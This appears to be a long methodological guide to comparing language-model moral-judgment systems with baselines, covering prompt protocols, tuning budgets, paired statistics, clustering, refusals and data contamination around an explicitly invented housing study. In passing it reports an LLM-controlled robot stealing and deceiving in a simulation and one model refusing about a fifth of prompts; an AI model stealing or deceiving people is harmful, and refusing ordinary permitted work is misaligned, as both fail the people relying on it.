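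Structured protocols agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, but only 35.7% of model-scenario units (one model judging one text) had the same verdict under all three protocols. The lower figure needs care because, from the description of the 14,400 evaluations, the three protocols appear to include the one with no instructions, which differs from the others far more than they differ from each other. On 100 stories in their original wording, the three structured formats, including the main one, led to the same verdict about 65% of the time.

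Sorting free-form replies also adds errors. In a check on 59 replies, the sorting model matched one human rater 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%, though the raters agreed with each other only 67.8% of the time.

The next table compares the effect of changing the protocol with the models' own inconsistency. The first column of figures gives the share of stories on which three runs of the main format did not all produce the same verdict. The other columns give the share of verdicts that differed from those under the main format, on the 100 stories in their original wording.

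| Model | Same protocol, three runs | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Repeated runs of the same model gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of stories, so random variation can't explain most of the changes. The contrast is probably somewhat too large, because the protocol study deliberately included many stories on which a model had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the least stable. Each model's figures also rest on only 100 stories, and Claude's 11% rate of changed verdicts is not far above the 6.2% from its repeated runs.

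GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system prompt. Nearly identical answers from three runs of one prompt therefore don't show that another prompt would produce the same answers. Placement may not be the only cause of the changes, since the two printed versions of the prompt also define the verdicts slightly differently.

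Some of the changes went mostly in one direction. The models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts in the main format and in 9.2% when they got only the story. Random changes partly cancel out over 300 cases, but a systematic shift doesn't. If asking for reasons first made a model more sympathetic to families with children, its agreement with the invented panel could rise or fall by many cases, depending on how sympathetic the panel was to those families.

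Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the same 1,200 texts. All of these models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

For the invented housing study, the simplest precaution is to use the same protocol for all the frontier-model prompts, so that only their content differs. When the researchers run the candidate's underlying model on its own, they should copy the candidate's protocol. If the software has its model give reasons before a verdict, the baseline should too, or the comparison will mix the effect of what the software adds to the model with the effect of giving reasons first. A second run of the criteria prompt, with the instructions in the user's message, would show whether their placement matters for these cases.

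### Negation and irrelevant text

Researchers can also bias a baseline by asking the question negatively. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 scenarios, including one about robbing a store to pay for a daughter's surgery. A model read a proposal and had to agree or disagree. The proposal came in four wordings, and the researchers counted disagreement with "they should not rob the store" as support for the robbery. These are the average rates of support across all the scenarios:

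| Wording of the proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 49% | 61% | 97% |

For each model and scenario, the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest support averaged 52 points. Not all of that gap is inconsistency. A person who thinks robbery would be permissible but not required can disagree with both "they should rob the store" and "they should not rob the store". The last two wordings also mention the daughter, which is a reason to answer differently. The first two rows make the cleanest comparison. Between them, support differs by only 4 points for the Chinese commercial models, 15 for the US ones and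 over 50 for the small open ones.

Elkins and Chun suspect that the small models fail to take in the word "not", but the figures fit equally well with a tendency to disagree with any proposal. In every wording, these models disagreed more often than they agreed, by as much as 97% to 3%. A model that always disagreed would have a gap of 100 points, and OLMo 3 7B, the most fragile model in the study, had that gap. Under either explanation, testing only one wording would give a misleading idea of how the model decides.

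Commercial models also differed widely. The average gap was 0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 20 for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning reduced the gap from 48 to 23 points for Grok 4.1 but helped other models less.

Asking "A or B?" avoids a bias towards yes or no, because neither answer expresses agreement or disagreement. If the candidate can only answer yes or no, the team could ask it both "Should household A get the place?" and "Should household B get the place?" on practice cases. Answering yes to both, or no to both, shows a bias that would distort its score. The order of the answer options can also distort the score, so Rao and colleagues ran each question with its three options in all six orders.

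Irrelevant text around the question can also change a model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short stories with no bearing on the decision, such as an account of a picnic or of a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B on average over 30% less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules. Even neutral stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1 did much better, and its verdicts on other people's conduct didn't shift significantly when the stories were in the system prompt. A team with a small open-weight baseline therefore has more reason to leave out greetings, company descriptions and anything else the model doesn't need.

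Finally, the style of the case files may affect the model's verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed, which is within the models' normal inconsistency. When they retold a story in neutral first-person or third-person language, 24.3% changed. The answer labels changed along with the narration, so the retelling may not explain all of these changes. But a team that rewrites its case files for the model, while the panel reads the originals, could easily introduce a difference of this kind.

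### No template is best for every model

Researchers could avoid these choices if one standard prompt worked well everywhere. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared ten prompt templates on four models. The short templates gave plain instructions, told the model to think step by step, assigned it a role, or provided five worked examples with or without reasons. Others asked for a plan, a discussion of values, or an argument from first principles. Of the two longest, one had the model criticize and revise its own answer, and the other had it work through a five-stage thought experiment.

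The shorter templates produced similar scores on ETHICS, the benchmark of short everyday acts. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% with plain instructions and 96.0% with its best template, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.6% and 92.8%. The differences were much larger on Scruples, which uses longer stories from the same Reddit forum and has five possible verdicts.

| Model | Plain instructions | Best template | Next best |
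|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 (role) | 0.57 (examples with reasons) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.66 (examples with reasons) | 0.63 (first principles) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.60 (examples with reasons) | 0.49 (first principles) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.49 | 0.59 (first principles) | 0.59 (examples without reasons) |

Gemini ranks last by a wide margin with plain instructions, but second when every model gets its best template. A candidate system with an accuracy of 0.50 would beat Gemini by 15 points in the first comparison and lose to it by 10 in the second. Choosing the template that suits one model can also put another at a disadvantage. Gemini's accuracy was only 0.46 with the role template, which was best for GPT-4.1.

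The worked examples came from the same data as the test items but did not include any of them. They may therefore have shown the models how people on this forum tend to assign blame, and Thomas and colleagues warn against expecting the same advantage on other data. Gemini's rise from 0.49 to 0.60 is best read as the benefit of using examples from the same source as the test items. The choice of examples also mattered, as Claude's score fell by 2.7 points when the researchers used only examples that blamed the author or the other person.

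The value named in a prompt can matter more. Claude's accuracy on Scruples fell from 0.61 to 0.54 when "self-direction" replaced "conformity" as the guiding value in the values template. A housing team that names a theory in its prompt should expect the choice of theory to affect the score similarly.

An elaborate prompt does not guarantee a fair baseline. In comparisons on matched items, the two longest templates did worse than the short ones on the judgment tasks. On Scruples, Gemini scored 0.15 with the thought-experiment prompt, below the 0.20 that random guessing among five verdicts would average. Part of the reason may be that a simple program had to find the verdict in a long reply.

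### Months of work against one sentence

Developers may be especially tempted to tune their own system harder than the baselines when the tuning involves prompts. They may revise a candidate's instructions for months and give the frontier model one sentence written on the day of the test. On the Scruples test, a team could have gained 25 points over Gemini by tuning its own prompt and leaving Gemini with plain instructions, even if its own system contained the same model.

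Prompts can also be tuned unequally in a study meant to compare them fairly. *ProMoral-Bench* compares fixed templates, but the researchers did some tuning for the role template. They asked each model for about ten ways of acknowledging its role, tried them on development cases (practice cases set aside for tuning), and kept the one that worked best. They made no such selection for plain instructions. It's unclear how much this helped the role template, which was GPT-4.1's best template on Scruples by less than three points.

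One remedy is to give the baseline the same tuning budget as the candidate, on the same development cases. Researchers can count the prompt versions they tried, the development cases they used and the hours they spent. The budgets can rarely match exactly, because months of work on a candidate include programming that a prompt doesn't need. A stated budget, such as 20 versions and two working days, is more realistic, and readers can compare it with what the candidate received. Even so, the same people usually tune both, and they may stop tuning the baseline early once it starts to beat the candidate.

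Another approach is to write several prompts, run them all on the test cases and report the range of scores. In the invented study, the frontier model scores between 228 and 246, a range that includes the candidate's 234. Readers can see that the result depends on the prompt. This approach takes little skill and requires only the extra runs. But if the prompts are untuned, all the scores may fall below what the model could achieve, and a deliberately silly prompt would lower the bottom of the range. The registered plan also has to name the prompt that decides the main claim.

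An outsider could write the prompt instead, as Ehud Reiter recommends for baselines in general. This person would get the panel's instructions and the development cases but not the candidate's results. An outsider has no motive to write a weak prompt but might still write one through lack of skill or interest. A small bonus for beating the candidate would help motivate them.

None of the studies described here compares these remedies, so the choice between them has to rest on reasoning. For the main comparison, the best protection is to have an outsider write the prompts with a stated budget and separate development cases, because this addresses both motive and effort. Reporting the range is a useful addition but a poor substitute for an outsider. A team that can't find one should at least tune the criteria prompt and publish the budget.

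### Reporting the best of ten prompts

Picking the prompt with the highest test score favors prompts that scored well by luck, just as it does with plain rules. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each would agree with the invented panel in 72% of cases in the long run. On 300 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 300), or 2.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.0 points, above the true value on average. A team that runs all ten prompts on the test cases and reports only the best score would publish about 76% for a prompt whose long-run agreement is 72%.

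Ten prompts for the same model won't have independent errors, because they will mostly fail on the same difficult cases. Researchers can estimate the effect from how often two prompts choose different households. With independent errors and 72% accuracy, they would do so in about 40% of cases (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). If every pair of prompts disagrees less often than that, the gain shrinks with the square root of the disagreement:

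| Cases in which two prompts choose different households | Average gain from reporting the best of ten |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 4.0 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 1.4 points |

Even two percentage points is six cases out of 300, as much as the frontier model's lead over the candidate in the invented study. If the researchers got the score of 240 by trying ten prompts on the test cases, that lead could be entirely due to choosing the best of the ten prompts.

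Selecting on development cases avoids this. On 100 such cases, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the best of ten equally good prompts with independent errors would score about 79% on them. On the 300 test cases it would score only about 72% on average, because chance raised its development score. The researchers should publish the test score and ignore the development score. With 100 development cases, they can spot a prompt that lowers a model's score by 25 points, but they can't reliably tell which of two good prompts is better when the difference is two points, so there is little point in trying hundreds of versions.

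A team that reported the lowest of the ten scores for its rival would gain the same four points. If it also reported the best of ten versions of its own system, the average gap between two equally good policies would be eight points, or 24 of the 300 cases. A team can also get a weak rival by writing a single poor prompt. In the invented study, leaving out the criteria lowers the frontier model's score by 12 cases, and a reader who sees only the bare question in the paper can't tell whether the team tried other prompts.

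## Running every policy on the same scenarios

Once the rules and prompts are fixed, the researchers run every policy on the same cases. A score depends on how hard the cases are as well as on the policy, so a baseline score copied from an earlier paper to avoid an expensive run may not be comparable.

Suppose a policy agrees with the invented housing panel in 95% of easy cases, where nearly every fact favours the same household, and in 65% of hard ones. It will score 77% on a set with 40% easy cases and 71% on a set with 20%. The six-point difference comes entirely from the mix of cases.

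Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two exams. If one student gets 50% this year and another got 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. When both sets of questions are random draws from the same pool, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, and a wider margin of error accounts for it. When the copied score comes from another city's files, or from dilemmas that another team chose because they were hard, no formula can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the cases.

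The same problem can arise within one study. To save money, Thomas and colleagues ran their two longest prompts on only 50 to 100 of the ETHICS items, depending on the model, and the short prompts on 850 to 1,700. For their significance tests, they kept only the items on which both prompts had produced a valid answer. This removes any difference in difficulty, but it leaves few items. If two prompts give different answers on 16 of 100 shared items, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about eight points. The restriction also excludes any item on which either prompt produced an unreadable answer. Long replies are the most likely to be unreadable, so this may make the long prompts look better than they are.

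### The paired calculation

Suppose that in the invented housing study, the candidate agrees with the panel in 234 of the 300 cases (78%), and the second of the three frontier models, using the criteria prompt, agrees in 216 (72%).

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 201 | 33 | 234 |
| Candidate wrong | 15 | 51 | 66 |
| Total | 216 | 84 | 300 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to test such a gap. The paper treats the cases as a random sample from a much larger number of possible cases, and asks how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. If the researchers had only the two totals, they would have to treat them as results from separate samples. The standard error of the gap would then be

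√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 300 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 300) = 0.0353, or 3.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is −0.9 to 12.9 points. It includes zero, so the candidate's lead could be due to chance.

The paired calculation uses the table's inner cells. Each case gets +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. With b = 33 cases of the first kind, c = 15 of the second and n = 300, the average is d = (b − c) ÷ n = 0.06, the same gap as before. Its standard error is

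√(((b + c) ÷ n − d²) ÷ n) = √((0.16 − 0.0036) ÷ 300) = 0.0228, or 2.3 points.

The 95% interval is now 1.5 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero. The data are the same, but the researchers no longer have to allow for the possibility that one policy got easier cases.

McNemar's test makes the same comparison using only the 48 cases in which exactly one policy was right. If the policies were equally good, each of those cases would have a 50% chance of favoring either one. The test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 18² ÷ 48 = 6.75, which gives p ≈ 0.009.

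Both the interval and the test rely on an approximation that works best in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals of this kind are usually too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. An exact coin-flip calculation for the 48 cases gives p ≈ 0.013, so the approximation does little harm here, but it could do much more harm in a subgroup of 40 cases.

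Pairing narrows the interval because policies tend to fail on the same cases. If the two policies' errors had been unrelated, exactly one policy would have been right in about 113 cases instead of 48, and the paired interval would have been as wide as the unpaired one.

If a paper prints only totals, readers can't do the paired calculation, but they can estimate its result. Wang compared many pairs of language models on many tests and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For the candidate, this formula gives 0.17, compared with 0.156 from the table. The formula is based on comparisons between language models, though, and a model and a fixed rule may well disagree more often than two models do.

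### How many cases the study needs

The paired variance, V = (b + c) ÷ n − d², also determines how many cases a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the 5% level, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d².

With V = 0.156 and d = 0.06, n is about 340 shared cases. With separate samples, V rises to 0.373 and n to about 810 cases for each policy, so the panel would have to vote on 1,620 cases instead of 340. With 300 cases, the chance of detecting a true six-point gap is about 75% if every policy decides the same cases, and 40% if each policy gets its own 300.

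Smaller gaps take far more cases to detect. The candidate leads the longest-homeless rule by three cases, or one point. If the two disagree about as often as the candidate and the prompted model do, the researchers would need about 12,500 cases to detect a true one-point gap. Even if they disagree in only 5% of cases, the researchers would need about 3,900. Few housing offices could provide that many, so the researchers can't tell which of the two is better. They can still report that any difference is probably small, which may be all the office needs to know before paying for software.

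Researchers should do this calculation before they collect the cases, using the smallest gap that would matter to the housing office. They can take the disagreement rate from practice cases.

### Asking a model more than once

A language model can make different choices on different runs, so Miller and Wang both divide the uncertainty in its score into two parts. One part comes from which cases happened to be in the test, and only more cases can reduce it. The other comes from the model's own variation, which researchers can reduce by asking the model about each case several times and averaging the scores. A model that agrees with the panel in seven answers out of ten would then get 0.7 for that case.

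How much it helps to ask a model each question several times and average the results depends on the task. In an example by Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking twice reduces the variance of its score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. In Wang's measurements, variation in the models' answers to the same question usually accounted for most of the uncertainty in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need a gap of about 11 points to differ significantly if researchers treat their scores as independent samples. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

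A housing study may gain much less. In the earlier invented example, a model changed its choice in 12 of the 300 cases (4%) on a second run. The variance from such changes is half that rate, 0.02, a small part of the 0.156 in the paired calculation. If the prompted model is that consistent, averaging many of its answers would narrow the interval only from 1.5–10.5 to about 1.8–10.2, so the money would be better spent on more cases.

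If a model answers each of 300 cases ten times, the sample size is still 300 cases. Treating the answers as 3,000 independent results would give a standard error less than a third of its proper size. Taking the most common of the ten answers, rather than averaging them, creates a new policy with its own expected score. This is a fair baseline mainly when the candidate policy also uses the most common of several answers.

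Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a bad idea unless the study is about the model at that temperature. In another of Miller's examples, the variance of a single answer is 1/4 at temperature 1, and averaging repeated answers can reduce it to 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many answers are averaged.

### Related scenarios

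These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Many sets of dilemmas break this assumption because they contain several versions of each story, such as 60 stories with five versions each, or pair the same household with several others. A policy that goes wrong on one version will probably go wrong on the rest.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For a paired comparison, researchers subtract the average difference d from each case's difference (+1, −1 or 0), add up the results within each group of related cases, and square each group's total. They then add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of cases. Clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, a similar test.

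For planning, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 300 invented cases are five versions each of 60 stories, and ρ is 0.3 for the differences between the candidate and the prompted model. The design effect is then 2.2, so the 300 cases carry as much information as about 136 unrelated ones. The interval widens from 1.5–10.5 to about −0.6 to 12.6, so the candidate's lead is no longer significant. Detecting a six-point gap with 80% probability would take 750 cases from 150 stories.

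The value of ρ can vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from templates. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. ρ was about 0.74 for these problems, but typically about 0.03 for programming tasks grouped by software project. Neither figure necessarily applies to moral dilemmas, but a team can estimate ρ from a pilot.

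Corrections also work badly with very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups from the test data, 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with tasks from two projects. Writing 60 stories with five versions each is therefore much safer than writing six with 50 each.

The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. The 2026 study asks models paraphrases of the same question and resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

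Newer guidance recommends mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the differences between policies while letting difficulty vary by group and by case. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, supports their use partly because they also estimate how hard each item is. But a mixed model can lose almost all the benefit of pairing if it omits differences between individual questions. This happened in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), where the paper's first version allowed only for differences between subjects.

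### Several baselines at once

A study with five baselines has five chances to find a significant difference by luck. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It reduced the rate to 4%.

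The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Applied to five of the comparisons in the invented housing study, it gives:

| Baseline | Only candidate right | Only baseline right | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
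| Waiting-list rule (174) | 90 | 30 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Second frontier model (216) | 33 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Candidate's underlying model (225) | 17 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Strongest frontier model (240) | 21 | 27 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Longest-homeless rule (231) | 24 | 21 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The lead over the second frontier model narrowly remains significant after correction. With the exact p-value of 0.013, the adjusted value would be 0.053 and the lead would no longer be significant. The result is weak evidence because it depends on which of two reasonable tests is used. Mandujano Reyes found a similar borderline case among six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it, but one of those three was not significant in a mixed model.

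Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons when they would report a win over any baseline the candidate happened to beat. If the registered plan names one main comparison, they can test it on its own and correct the others together. A claim that the candidate beats all five baselines needs no correction if all five tests are significant. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, guards against selective reporting by testing every pair of models before applying a correction. It can also calculate clustered errors and sample sizes.

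### What "the same scenarios" includes

For two policies to face the same test, they need the same options as well as the same 300 files and the same facts and criteria, which information parity covers. If the panel could vote "no preference" and the software can't, the team has to decide before the run how to score the cases where the panel voted that way.

Exclusions must be the same for every policy too. Suppose the researchers review the 66 files the candidate got wrong and drop ten as too unclear to count. The candidate's score rises from 78.0% to 80.7%. Some of those ten may be unclear, but so may some of the files the candidate got right, which nobody checked. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing the exclusions before they run any policy.

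Only the order of the options should vary. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, is a useful example. It gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, in some runs with a ranked list of moral rules to follow, and shuffled the labels of the options at random for each run. Each model answered once at temperature 0, to show its single most likely choice, and ten times at temperature 1, to show how its choices were distributed. The main score comes from the ten runs. *CORDA* calculated its margins of error by resampling dilemmas, so that ten answers to the same dilemma weren't counted as ten dilemmas.

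Shuffling matters because the order of the options can change moral choices a lot. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, at six levels of severity, then repeated the questions with the order reversed. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and level, the reversal changed either the ranking of the violations or whether the answers formed a consistent ranking at all. This test is strict, because a single swap in a ranking of seven counts as a change, but some changes were large. For Grok at one level, the violation ranked worst fell to second from last. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable.

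For a paired comparison, researchers should draw the order of the options once per case and use it for every policy. Otherwise the panel's choice might, by luck, be listed first more often for one policy than for another. Running every case in both orders and averaging the two scores is better still. This doubles the number of runs, but the sample size is still 300 cases. The team should also report how often the choice changed, because averages can hide it. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all levels and orders, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking of moral values. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the sets of answers that went into the average.

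### Refusals and unreadable answers

A rule always returns a household, but a model may decline to choose or write something that the scoring program can't read. Suppose the second frontier model in the invented housing study gave a readable choice in only 270 cases at first, and 201 of those choices agreed with the panel. It refused in 24 of the other cases and gave an unreadable answer in six. The team kept asking until it had a choice in all 30. Fifteen of the late answers matched the panel, which is how the model reached 216. Other treatments of the same 30 cases give other results:

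| Treatment of the 30 cases | Model's score | Candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 201 of 300 (67.0%) | 11.0 points |
| Give the place to the household that has waited longer (right in 9) | 210 of 300 (70.0%) | 8.0 points |
| Ask again until the model chooses (right in 15) | 216 of 300 (72.0%) | 6.0 points |
| Leave them out for both policies (candidate: 210 of 270) | 201 of 270 (74.4%) | 3.3 points |

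The lead is more than three times as large in the first row as in the last, although the model's original answers are the same in every row. A team that wanted a weak baseline could choose the one in the first row.

The best way to handle refusals depends on the study's question. Counting them as errors is reasonable if the office needs a decision in every case. Using a default is better if the office already has a procedure for cases the software doesn't answer. Asking again shows what the model would choose under pressure, but it changes the elicitation protocol and gives the model extra attempts, so the candidate must get the same number of attempts. Leaving the refused cases out is the riskiest treatment, because a model that refuses all the hard cases is then scored only on the easy ones.

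Every dilemma in CORDA states what will happen if nobody acts, and Singh and colleagues counted a refusal or an unreadable answer as choosing that outcome by default. This hardly mattered for nine of the ten models, since they refused fewer than 2.6% of the prompts. The tenth, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19.0% overall and 28.9% of the medical ones. Much of its score therefore reflects the outcomes the researchers wrote for inaction.

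The moral rules used for scoring determine whether those refusals help or hurt a model. In the version of the trolley problem that requires pushing someone, CORDA's default is that five people die. A refusal therefore fails completely under a rule to minimize deaths, but it obeys the most important rule in a list that starts by forbidding direct physical harm.

The team should count unreadable answers separately, because they may reflect problems with the scoring program more than with the model. Most of them can be fixed on practice cases. For real refusals, the registered plan should choose one way to treat them in the main comparison, preferably the one closest to what the office would do, and set a limit on repeated prompting. Readers also need the number of refusals at the first attempt to recalculate the score.

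### When policies reach different situations

In a simulation with many steps, policies that start in the same situation face different ones once their decisions differ. Suppose a simulated housing office fills one place a week. In the first week, the candidate policy houses family A and the waiting-list rule houses family B. In the second week, B is still waiting in one simulation and A in the other, so the two policies face different choices. By the tenth week, the two waiting lists may have few households in common. Researchers can then no longer compare the policies case by case, and the unit of analysis becomes the whole run.

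Running both policies with the same random seed helps a little. The same new families can then arrive in the same weeks, so neither policy gets an easier year by luck. The researchers can pair the runs by seed and use the paired formula on the final results. This requires a separate sequence of random numbers for arrivals, because if one policy used a number from a shared sequence to break a tie, every later event would change. A seed also can't control a commercial language model that answers differently on each run.

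The remaining remedy is to do many runs, but many studies do few. In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a robot controlled by a language model in a small town with two human characters. Each of the three started with 15 units of food and could get more only from the others. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each model and prompt, for about six simulated days, and counted violations such as stealing and deception. The robot averaged 4.33 violations per run with DeepSeek-R1, 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3 and none with GPT-4o.

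The average of 4.33 represents 13 violations in three runs, which might have been spread evenly or nearly all come from one bad run. Three runs per model are too few to rule out chance, even if the two models' results don't overlap at all. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the highest three from the lowest three, so chance alone would produce this separation one time in ten. With four runs per model, the figure falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

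The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the human characters make decisions. The text describes them as following rules, but the notes to the results name GPT-4o as their default decision-maker. If GPT-4o controlled them, their behaviour would also have varied between runs, which is another reason to do more runs. According to the paper, a simulated day cost at most a dollar, so 30 six-day runs would have cost no more than $180 per model and prompt.

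Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment, which tested whether a prompt could reduce unethical behaviour. They put the robot in a very unequal starting position and judged only its next step, so earlier events couldn't affect the result. Researchers can do the same with any simulation by saving a few hundred situations from it and recording what every policy does next in each one. This restores the paired comparison. But the saved situations depend on which policy was playing, and a more careful policy might never have reached them. A study can report both the single decisions, as evidence about judgment, and the full runs, as evidence about consequences.

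### Dilemmas that a model may have read

Identical scenarios can still favour one policy if they were used to develop it. Language models' training text includes famous dilemmas, essays about them and, for some benchmarks, the published answers. A model trained on a case along with the panel's vote may repeat that vote. The rule "choose the household that has been homeless longer" stores no past cases, but a person who studied the published cases before writing a rule would have a similar advantage.

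Suppose a model agrees with the panel in 70% of cases it has never seen, but in 95% of those it has read. If 60 of the 300 cases were already on the internet, it will score 75%. The extra five points would disappear in a real housing office, where every file is new. If the candidate contains the same model, it probably benefits too, so comparing the candidate with the model is less distorted than comparing either with a rule.

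Singh and colleagues raise the concern that models may remember the trolley-style cases in CORDA. They added less familiar settings, such as scarce-resource allocation and rescues involving robots, but didn't measure how much the models remembered.

The simplest protection is to use cases that can't be in the model's training data, such as unpublished files or scenarios written after the developer finished collecting that data. The team should keep the panel's votes private until all the runs are over. Before sending the cases to a commercial model, the team should also check that the developer won't train on them, because otherwise the next version may have been trained on the test. Changing the names and numbers in a published dilemma is a weaker protection, because the model may still match it to the original.

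If a study has to use public cases, a fixed rule can help measure the effect of memory. Suppose the model scores 75% on 300 published cases and 68% on 300 new ones, while the longest-homeless rule scores 77% and 76%. The rule's small drop suggests that the new cases are only slightly harder, so up to six points of the model's seven-point drop may be due to memory. With sets of this size, the margin of error on this comparison is also about six points, so only a large effect would be clear.

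## Scoring the policies and interpreting the differences

Once every policy has decided the same cases, researchers can count how often each was right, but the ranking also depends on what they count as right. Zhu and Lazar compared models on 100 dilemmas in two ways. When a judge model checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's written analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.9 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5. When the models instead wrote their own scoring guides and the same judge compared those with the philosophers' guides, Llama scored 86.2 and Gemini 83.6. If a paper reported only one of these tests, its choice of test would determine which model ranked higher. Llama's higher score on the second test doesn't mean it reasons better, because a list can cover many points without weighing them.

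### Labels that favour one of the policies

If researchers derive the labels from a rule, that rule will always get a perfect score. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tests whether emotional stories sway eight language models that have to apply written rules. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant needs a credit score of 680 and has 672, so the label is "deny" however sad the applicant's story is. If the score is 700, the label is "approve". These labels are suitable for testing whether models stick to a stated rule, and the stories had almost no effect on the decisions. The same labels would be useless for comparing a model with a fixed rule, because one line of code that checks for a score of at least 680 would be right every time.

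Labels can also come from a language model. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how seeing three similar past cases, each with a recorded decision, affects a model's decision on a new refund request or insurance claim. For part of the study, the researchers invented policies for six organizations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drafted 379 past cases meant to be clear approvals or clear denials. DeepSeek then decided each case twice, and the researchers kept the 288 that it decided as intended both times, using that decision as the label.

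The team used these labels to select and mark the past cases, not to score the models' accuracy. The main result is that approvals rose by 53.7 percentage points for DeepSeek, and by about 31 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, when the team switched the decisions recorded on the past cases from "deny" to "approve". The new requests were close calls for DeepSeek, which may explain its higher figure. The main result would hold even if some of the labels were wrong.

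The source of the labels matters more in a side experiment, in which DeepSeek or Haiku decides the stored cases again to catch wrong labels. Yao and colleagues warn that the labels can favour DeepSeek there. The bias would be much worse if another team used the 288 cases to test accuracy. DeepSeek would score close to 100%, because the selection removed the 91 cases that DeepSeek hadn't decided as intended both times. Any other model would lose a point whenever it disagreed with DeepSeek, even if it was right, because DeepSeek can decide a case the same way twice and still be wrong.

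For another part of the study, a person wrote and labelled the cases, using paraphrases of nine real policies. Three annotators who couldn't see the labels then judged 20 of the past cases and agreed with all 20 labels. This check doesn't depend on any of the models being tested, but with a sample this small, up to about 14% of the labels could still be wrong.

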